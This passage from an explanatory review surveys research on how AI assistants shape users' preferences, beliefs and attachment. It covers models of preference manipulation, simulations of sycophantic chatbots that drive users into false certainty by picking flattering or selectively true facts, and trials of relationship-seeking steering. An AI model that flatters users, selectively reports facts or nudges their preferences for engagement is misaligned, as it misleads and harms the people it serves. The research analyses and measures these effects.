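Personalisation could produce a softer kind of lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that keeps a running average of what it has learned about a user's values and pulls her towards that average, in proportion to its distance from her present values. If her interest in politics has risen from 2 to 8 on some scale but the assistant's estimate has only reached 5, its influence pulls her back towards 5. An assistant that adapts slowly would therefore keep its users closer to their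 past values. This pull is an assumption of the model, not a measured effect.

Three of the other objectives are meant to exclude influence on the user's preferences. One scores events by the preferences the user would have had without the AI. Another forbids any policy that alters how her preferences would have developed. This would allow the assistant to help her see friends if doing so did not change her preferences, but it would also rule out a tutor whose pupils come to enjoy mathematics. A third optimises only one step ahead, which permits clickbait. Designers could also treat one set of preferences as correct, but the result would then depend on whether they chose the right set.

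The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows only "unambiguously desirable" policies, meaning those that score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. Among these, the system picks one whose score under any of those reward functions could not be raised without lowering its score under another. Suppose that a week in which the assistant does nothing is worth 5 to the woman under either set of preferences, or 20 over four weeks. Constant help fails because it is worth only 12 under her changed preferences, and constant chatting fails because it is worth only 8 under her original ones. No mixture of the two reaches 20 under both sets of preferences, so the assistant must do nothing. If an idle week were worth 0 instead, constant help and constant chatting would both pass, and the rule would not determine which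 to use.

All eight objectives either permit influence that people may reasonably object to or are too cautious to be very useful. Carroll and colleagues reach this result while assuming that the designer already knows every preference the user could have and how each action changes it. Real developers would have to estimate both, which makes the practical problem harder. But the examples are small and purpose-built, so they show that each objective can fail, not that a particular product does. People manage, without any agreed theory, to help friends and children whose wants are changing, and Carroll and colleagues take some encouragement from that.

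### Legitimate and illegitimate preference change

The worked example could use the same numbers but be about practising the violin instead of chatting with the assistant. The user begins with little interest, the assistant encourages her for a week, and from then on she loves it. Many people would call this assistant a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own cases, where changing the story but keeping the mathematical structure can reverse the verdict. Whether a change is legitimate must therefore depend on something the scores do not include.

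A user's later approval is not enough to justify an assistant's influence, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health, which works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feels fine about it. But requiring approval in advance would block changes that people are later glad of, such as losing a prejudice they once endorsed.

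Some cases are easier because only the person's information changes. A man who stops wanting a drug after reading about its side effects still cares about his health, and an assistant could aim at what he would want if he were well informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes such learning from genuine value change, which happens through drift, decision or a transformative experience. After a value change, the new preferences are no better informed than the old, so an assistant cannot decide which should count by asking what the person would want with better information.

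It is also hard to tell from a person's answers what kind of change has occurred. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines shifts in the moral preferences people express when giving feedback to train AI. A developer should follow a shift if it reflects authentic reconsideration but filter it out if it is random variation, so choosing the right method requires knowing how the shift came about.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn this concern with process into rules. They start from research in psychology and economics which suggests that preferences have layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to identity and values, that they change over time, and that people partly construct them through interaction, including by answering questions about them. An AI that people use every day will inevitably take part in that construction. Kanwal and Tran therefore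 let the system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It should not set the layers of her preferences against one another.
- She should still endorse the course of events at the end of the period.
- Its influence on her preferences should stay within set limits.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

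In the worked example, requiring endorsement would not protect the user, because by the end she likes chatting. Scoring by final preferences has the same weakness. The rule about layers could help if she still believed that friendship mattered most while spending every evening with the assistant. The limit on influence would probably catch the change. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline. If distance is the sum of the changes in her two values, and the baseline is that she stays as she was, the distance is 3 + 7 = 10. A designer could forbid anything above, say, 4.

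The formula needs more work. Kanwal and Tran present one of its limits as a control on the speed of change, but as written it caps how far the user may be from the baseline at any moment, however quickly she got there. A second limit caps the sum of that distance over all the steps. A lasting change counts again at every step, so even a welcome one, such as a love of the violin, would eventually exceed any fixed limit unless the baseline changed too.

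Much of the moral judgement lies in choosing the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. They accept that a no-intervention baseline works poorly when existing preferences result from addiction or discrimination, because it would protect preferences that harm the person. They leave the choice of baseline open, along with the distance measures, the tolerances and the division into layers.

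Their proposal is more useful as a way to divide responsibility. It separates the actions a trained model selects from the interaction structure that designers and institutions control, meaning how the product frames options, presents information and asks for input. It also sets stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a persistent, personalised assistant would need far more scrutiny than a calculator.

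### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Changes in belief seem easier to judge than changes in preference, because a belief about the world can be true or false. But a user can reach a false belief through a series of sensible steps. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who revises her confidence exactly according to probability theory. When she learns a fact, she multiplies her odds on a claim by how likely the fact would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

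Suppose such a person is undecided about whether a food supplement works, so her odds are 1 to 1. Of the six relevant facts, three double the odds and three halve them, so someone who learned all six would remain undecided. A chatbot that reports only the three favourable facts raises her odds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89% confidence. The chatbot has told her nothing false and her arithmetic is correct, but she has mistakenly treated the selected facts as a fair sample.

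*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a repeated version of this situation. In each round, the user voices an opinion with a probability that matches her confidence, so if she is 70% sure of a claim, she asserts it 70% of the time. The chatbot privately draws two facts. It then either reports one of them at random or replies sycophantically, with whichever claim, true or invented, most raises her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. She updates her belief and the next round begins. The sycophantic replies always support her latest opinion rather than promoting a fixed view.

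The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates from 0 to 100%. The user began undecided, and each fact shifted her odds by a ratio of 3 to 2, rather than the 2 to 1 used in the supplement example. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever she reached 99% confidence in the false answer. A user who trusts the chatbot reaches that level once it has reported twelve more facts for the false answer than against it.

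Simulated users hardly ever became sure of a falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. This became significantly more frequent at a sycophancy rate of only 10%, and at 100% it happened in half of the conversations. At that rate, the replies contained no information about the world, and early statements were equally likely to tip the user towards the truth or the falsehood. At intermediate rates, some users became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

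Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. This comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop, because random errors do not build on what the user said last.

#### Truthful chatbots and warned users

When Chandra and colleagues restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts, as developers might try to do, spirals became rarer but did not disappear, and even a 10% sycophancy rate raised their frequency significantly. Spirals persist because the chatbot can choose which true facts to report. In the model, any one fact has a 40% chance of pointing towards the false answer, so an impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. With two facts to choose from, a fully sycophantic chatbot can find a misleading one 64% of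 the time when the user has just voiced the false answer, so more than half of the facts she then learns support her error, although all of them are true.

Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies but has to estimate from its behaviour how often it does so, while also estimating the truth. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. They became less frequent from 60% upwards because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. The truthful sycophant misled these informed users more than the one that invented claims, probably because selective truth is harder to detect statistically.

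These results count against treating accuracy checks or warnings as complete solutions, and they support reducing sycophancy itself. They are weaker evidence about how many real users are at risk. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put sycophancy at roughly 50–70% across several leading models of the time, but a rate from a question-and-answer test does not translate directly into the rate used in their mathematical model. Being 99% confident of a false claim is also not the same as having a clinical delusion. Finally, the simulated user has no source of information other than the chatbot and cannot leave the conversation.

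Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but not every departure from ideal reasoning would make people less resistant. A stubborn person who gives each new fact less weight than she should would learn the truth more slowly, but would also spiral more slowly. Someone who already wants to believe the false answer would probably do worse than the model predicts.

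*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) presents a related model, which suggests that the result does not depend on one particular set-up. In this model, the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot generates examples on the assumption that it is true. The user treats these examples as independent evidence and becomes steadily more certain of her hypothesis, even without a prior bias towards agreeable evidence. Across a population of such users, however, beliefs come no closer to the truth.

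### Simulated conversations between two language models

In these Bayesian models, only the user's beliefs change, while the chatbot follows a fixed rule. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that both change. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their account, the user expresses fears, the chatbot adapts to them and validates them, and the user, now more convinced, writes still more fearful messages.

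To test whether this could happen, they simulated 300 ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a given degree of paranoia. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six styles, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. The user began every conversation by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. A third copy then rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

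Dohnány and colleagues used regression to test whether the paranoia in one message predicted the paranoia in the next, controlling for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's own earlier level of paranoia. It did in both directions, with statistically significant coefficients of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

The coefficient for the user's influence on the chatbot is more trustworthy than the one for the chatbot's influence on the user. GPT-4o-mini, the only chatbot tested, did become more paranoid in response to paranoid text, but the user whose reactions were measured was the same model playing a person. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the text they receive, so two copies in conversation could amplify each other's paranoia even if no human would react that way. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots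 to reinforce paranoia and used another copy of the model as the judge. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking and present the simulation as groundwork for controlled studies.

Dohnány and colleagues also consider the perceived relationship important, because they theorise that users who trust a chatbot as a companion will be less sceptical of it. The simulations did not vary the perceived relationship, and they concede that direct evidence is limited. They cite an experiment on general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more when they considered a chatbot intelligent, but considering it conscious was a weaker predictor. An assistant may therefore be able to change someone's mind without seeming like a friend.

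### What simulated users cannot show about people

Studies comparing simulated and real users give reasons for caution about simulation, even on practical tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) measured how often AI agents completed tasks for users played by a language model and for human participants in the United States. On the hardest tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of the human ones. On a group of moderate tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. Because the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on the moderate ones, no single correction would fix both errors.

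Simulated users also tend to write too much, slip out of their assigned role and pursue their goals inconsistently, according to *MirrorBench* (2026). The same paper cites earlier work in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document writing. A simulation may therefore show which of two assistants is better at a narrow task but poorly predict how a person would respond to either. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of behaviour in interactive settings as scarce.

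Attachment and preference change differ from these tasks more than the tasks differ from one another. A model instructed to play a lonely man will not sleep badly after a late conversation or gradually stop calling his brother. Ten simulated turns cannot reproduce the effects of three months of interaction, and a persona whose tastes change because the prompt allows it cannot be used to estimate how fast a person's tastes would change. The Bayesian models have a similar gap because Chandra and colleagues set the strength of the evidence and the user's starting beliefs by hand. Researchers can narrow this gap by estimating such quantities from real conversations, as one group did by fitting a statistical model to chat logs.

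## Month-long randomised trials with users

Randomised trials with users can track attachment and preferences over several weeks. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, so the groups should differ on average only in the version they use. If one group later reports more attachment, that group's version is the likely cause. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial of this kind with 2,028 British adults. They varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users, whether it remembered them, and what users discussed with it.

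### A steering vector with five doses

Researchers could simply instruct a model to be friendly, but such instructions work unevenly, and a user who asks for a different manner can undo them. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Software multiplies it by a chosen number, λ (lambda), and adds it to the activations at one layer:

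new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose the activations for one token were just three numbers, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the steering vector was 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. With λ at +0.5, the new activations would be 0.4, −0.95 and 0.4. With λ at −0.5, they would be 0, −1.05 and 0.6. With λ at 0, the activations would stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues wanted a vector that controls relationship-seeking behaviour. They first had three language models write thousands of paired replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for example through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or signs of interest in the user, and the other was distant. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely.

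The search scores a vector by how it changes the probabilities of the two replies. If adding it makes the friendly reply three times as likely and the distant one half as likely, the ratio between them rises by a factor of 6. The method multiplies the natural logarithm of 6, which is 1.79, by a constant of 0.1 and applies the logistic loss, which gives 0.61. A vector with no effect has a loss of 0.69, and the search selects for lower loss. The method subtracts the vector in a random half of cases and scores the opposite shift, so that a single vector works in both directions.

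The trial used five doses, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At 0, participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, without steering. Below, "warm" refers to the two models with positive doses and "cold" to the two with negative doses.

A separate group of 297 people tested the doses first. They rated the model as steadily more sociable, personal and human-like as λ increased, while its replies stayed coherent. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, its scores for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, even at the extreme doses of −1.5 and +1.5. Scores for models that had only a written instruction moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

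The vector also changed how much the model agreed with people. On tests of sycophancy, the average score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warm models were probably still more sycophantic than its cold ones. Some of the effects of warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy, and the trial's design cannot separate the two.

### Who talked to which model

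Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five doses, one of two topics, and an AI with or without memory, making 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. Half of the participants chose from a menu of emotional and personal subjects, such as health, careers and relationships. The other half discussed UK policy questions with an AI that argued for each proposal. The memory condition used the conversation summaries described earlier.

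Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 1,820 reached the final one. Dropout did not differ between conditions. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks.

In a second study, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 other people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and surveyed them again about a month later. They again randomised the dose, topic and memory condition, but they did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. Although both groups came from the same online panel, any difference in results between a month of conversations and a single session could partly reflect who joined each study.

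### Appeal fades while attachment remains

Most ratings ran from 0 to 100. The main comparison is the average for the warm models minus the average for the cold ones.

| Participants' rating | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.40 |
| The AI is likeable | +5.44 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
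| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold models. Judgements of helpfulness stayed steady. Developers usually train on ratings from single interactions, which would overestimate how much people enjoy a warm assistant a month later.

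Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all conditions, and faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues attribute the rise to the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The weekly question was about that week's conversations, but in the fourth week the conversations were ending for good. A late jump is consistent with participants having become attached, but it is weaker evidence than a steady rise would be that their attachment grew throughout the month.

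Participants' feeling of being understood fell over the same period by an average of 1.70 points a week, and it fell faster with the warm models. Those with a warm model still felt more understood than those with a cold one, but the gap narrowed. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with lasting human relationships, in which early excitement also fades but the bond usually deepens.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the trial also tested whether they would spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. At the end, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, and could either finish immediately or stay to say goodbye. The 44% who stayed reported much more separation distress than those who left, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in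 the single-session study. Politeness could explain many goodbyes after one session, but it does not obviously explain the increase. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models.

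#### A change in what people want

The result most relevant to mutual influence is the 5.83-point rise in people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues asked about this before and after the month and adjusted for the first answer. Because warm models were randomly assigned, the difference is evidence that the model changed people's preferences. In the single-session study, the corresponding difference a month later was 1.29 points and not statistically significant. Repeated contact therefore seems to matter, although people were not randomised between the two studies.

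People who felt more separation distress were more likely to want AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could become a cycle, in which use creates attachment and so increases demand for more use. The association between distress and wanting companionship is only a correlation, and the trial measured intentions, not whether anyone later downloaded a companion app.

#### The strongest effects at a moderate dose

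Users' engagement, attachment, view of the AI as a friend and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1. The decline does not seem to come from garbled replies, since the earlier test had found them coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that claims a childhood or declares strong feelings may go beyond what users will accept from software.

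To see where commercial products fall on this scale, Kirk and colleagues collected replies to 100 prompts from each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year of release. The median model from 2025 scored about as high as the steered Llama would at λ = 0.28, so it already leaned towards warmth. However, people may react differently to two models with the same score, and one-off replies are weak evidence of how a model behaves in its twentieth conversation with someone.

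#### Topic mattered more than warmth for reliance

Talking about personal matters raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with talking about politics, about three times the effect of a warm model. It also raised comfort with sharing personal thoughts by 6.66 points. Between the first and fourth weeks, the gap in reliance grew from 7.21 to 10.06 points, and the gap in comfort with sharing grew from 4.15 to 9.26.

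The appeal of personal conversations faded, as it did with the warm models. At first, participants found them more likeable and engaging than political ones. Over the month as a whole, they were no more engaging, and participants rated them 4.34 points less helpful. Part of the gap in reliance may exist because someone who talks about her job has more reason to want the AI's help or act on its advice than someone who debates housing policy.

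### Memory and beliefs about the AI

Participants noticed whether the AI remembered them. Asked whether it seemed to recall earlier conversations, those with memory gave an average rating of 83.6 and those without it 33.0. Yet memory had few detectable effects. It moved people's view of the AI 2.98 points from tool towards friend and raised their impression that AI seems conscious by 4.53 points, but it did not detectably change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or their emotional and social health. One explanation is that warmth already gives an impression of personal attention. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. This supports the suspicion that conversational manner produces some of the effects that the argument about deepening relationships attributes to memory. Memory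 may still matter in products that keep years of detail, or in an assistant that uses what it knows to act for someone.

Warmth had much larger effects on these beliefs. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth shifted their ratings 14.48 points towards friend, among the largest effects in the trial. The shift appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed stable.

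Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem and, separately, whether they really are conscious. A month with a warm model raised ratings of how conscious they seem by 11.01 points. The researchers combined the question about whether they really are conscious with others about emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain, and this combined score rose by 4.93 points. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so four weeks with one model had changed what people believed about other assistants too. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on the combined score a month later.

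### Liking, wanting and number needed to harm

Because averages can hide opposite responses, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in "liking" (the combined daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was) and "wanting" (the weekly rating of separation distress). They then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
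| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, whom Kirk and colleagues describe as showing signals of dependency formation. This figure is easy to overinterpret, because even people whose ratings barely moved fall into one of the four groups, and a jump in sadness in the last week pushed many people's wanting upwards. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown this combination. The observed share is lower because liking and wanting usually moved together.

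The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative than the overall share. People with warm models were more likely to show the pattern than people with cold ones (odds ratio 1.28). Kirk and colleagues convert this into a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups.

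The conversion requires both the odds ratio and how common the pattern is without the exposure. Suppose the pattern occurs in 21% of people with a cold model, which would fit the overall rate. Their odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with a warm model, which is a risk of 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23. For every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern.

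The number was also 23 for discussing emotional topics instead of politics. Discussing emotional topics with a warm model most resembles real AI companionship, and the number for people who did this was 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold model.

The statistical support for the first of these numbers is modest. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase in risk, and obtained a p-value of 0.025 for warmth. A two-sided test, which also looks for a decrease, would give about 0.05, roughly the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the combined condition is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002. In both cases, the "harm" is a pair of diverging trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks. Nobody diagnosed the participants with a dependency, and their use could not escalate as the definition of dependence requires, because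 the researchers set the schedule.

### No detectable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. They used standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary, to measure differences.

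Users of the warm and cold models did not differ detectably in their emotional or social health scores. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so warmth is unlikely to have a large average effect in either direction. For social health, the estimate was +0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.10.

Warm models improved people's mood during conversations by 2.53 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. A user could reasonably conclude from each conversation that the AI was good for her, even if she was no better off after a month.

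People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 48th percentiles of the population. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only a single session. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while the political group had better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations had an opportunity cost, meaning that people missed a benefit they could have had from doing something else. This explanation relies on the comparison with single-session users, which was made between studies and was not randomised. It is also unclear why discussing politics with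 a chatbot would improve emotional health.

### Ten minutes a day with an older model

The trial's sessions were short and compulsory, so it provides limited evidence about heavy use. Someone who talks to an AI for ten minutes on a weekday because a researcher pays her has little chance to lose sleep over it or see less of her friends. People who seek out a companion app choose when to start and stop, and those who do not stop may be at greatest risk. Kirk and colleagues studied a sample of the general adult population and acknowledge that more vulnerable users could suffer harms that would not show up in the average results.

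The model was also far smaller than the leading systems of 2025, because steering requires access to a model's internal activations. A more capable assistant might hold people's interest for longer, use memories more skilfully or avoid the awkwardness of the highest dose. The AI only talked with participants and did not do tasks for them, such as booking trips or answering emails, so the trial provides no evidence about the reliance that develops when people delegate work.

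The design mainly captures one side of mutual influence, the assistant's effect on the user, because the dose stayed fixed for the whole month and the model was not trained on participants' reactions. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the AI in weekly tasks, but Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for a separate paper. Their published findings therefore show changes in attachment, demand for AI and beliefs about AI, but not whether a warmer assistant is better at changing people's moral views or persuading them to donate.

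### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a four-week trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

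None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these four outcomes. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who used it more had worse outcomes regardless of condition. This second finding is a correlation, because the amount of use was not randomly assigned. Lonely people may use chatbots more, an explanation with some support from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long observational study in which people who felt less socially connected later increased their use of social chatbots.

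A companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, gave a more favourable account of voice models, reporting that they were associated with better emotional well-being once the analysis controlled for how long people used them. Such an adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for an hour but doesn't change how long others talk. Among people who talked for an hour, the voice group would then contain more lonely people than the text group, so a comparison between them would reflect this difference in loneliness as well as any effect of voice. The finding that the assigned conditions made no significant difference is more reliable evidence about cause and effect.

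Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT. They built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which used a language model to check conversations for a particular sign of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. No person read the conversations. Their paper reports over 3 million conversations, while the MIT Media Lab's abstract for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* gives over 4 million. OpenAI has also cited "nearly 40 million" interactions. This figure probably counts classifications, since each conversation went through several classifiers and the paper reports 36 million classifications.

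The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most conversations were neutral or about practical tasks. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users would be a poor measure of that group.

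The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Power users, who gave 1,743 of the responses, were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to report distress when its voice or personality changed, although few people in either group considered it a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up on the website. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used ChatGPT only through that mode would not have seen the survey.

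The logs and the survey show where emotional use occurs and suggest who might be at risk, but they cannot establish how that use affected anyone. The trial that could have shown this found no significant difference between the assigned conditions. It also compared only different ways of using ChatGPT, so it would have found no difference if every version had made people equally lonelier or equally less lonely.

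### Trials that compare AI with no AI

A French trial addressed that gap in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026), 12,365 people took part, about six times as many as in the British trial.

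People in the first group used AI much more for social and emotional purposes, as requested. They enjoyed the conversations, but at the end of the month they reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction and more depressive feelings than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

The researchers committed to an analysis before they had results. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), is dated 3 January, and the trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, gives 5 January as the start date. This makes it less likely that they searched through many outcomes for a striking one. The measures of meals and hours spent with others also help because they are more concrete than a general feeling of loneliness, though they too are self-reported.

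It is unclear which part of the request caused the decline, because the trial compared AI conversations with ordinary life and so cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection. Participants knew what they had been asked to do, and a daily reminder to discuss personal matters could lead someone to dwell on her problems even if she wrote about them in a notebook instead. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which would make people less inclined to go out or call somebody. The trial also does not show what happens to people who choose to have such conversations.

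The French and British results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in health between people using warm and cold models, but all of their participants were talking to an AI. Their closest equivalent to the French comparison was between a month of emotional conversations and a single session. It showed no change in emotional health and was not randomised. The French participants could also talk for as long as they liked and use commercial products with whatever memory and conversational style those products had. The French trial is therefore better evidence on whether adding personal AI conversations to ordinary life reduces loneliness, while the British trial is better evidence on the features of the AI.

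Smaller trials have used more demanding comparisons. At the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, but students felt less negative after chatting with it than after writing.

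Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suggests that students who texted Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it, since students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, but the trial did not test this directly. Human company was as easy to reach as the AI, and after the trial ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used Sam and then those who had kept a journal.

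*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared an AI companion with word games over 21 days and found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. On days 7 and 14, participants with the companion expressed a stronger desire to connect socially than those who played games, which does not fit easily with the idea that AI simply replaces the wish for human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. The trial had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect on loneliness in either direction.

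### Where studies find benefit

The clearest benefits appear soon after a conversation. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which using an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a person, and more than watching YouTube or playing video games. In the longer trials, the British participants' mood also improved during conversations, and the Canadian students felt better after talking to Sam. These short-term benefits need not conflict with the trials' month-end results, because someone can feel better after each day's conversation without being less lonely at the end of the month.

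Benefits are also better supported for chatbots that deliver a specific psychological treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds relatively strong evidence that these programs relieve symptoms in the short term, but says the evidence that companions designed for open-ended conversation reduce loneliness is still emerging. A program of exercises has a purpose other than prolonging the conversation, so its results are a poor guide to the effects of an assistant that someone talks to every night.

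The Canadian researchers acknowledge that older people who live alone may have more to gain than students surrounded by potential friends. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, in which loneliness fell significantly in a group that followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant. The other group also used a voice assistant twice a day, so the study had no group without one.

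## Experiments on memory, personal knowledge and delegated tasks

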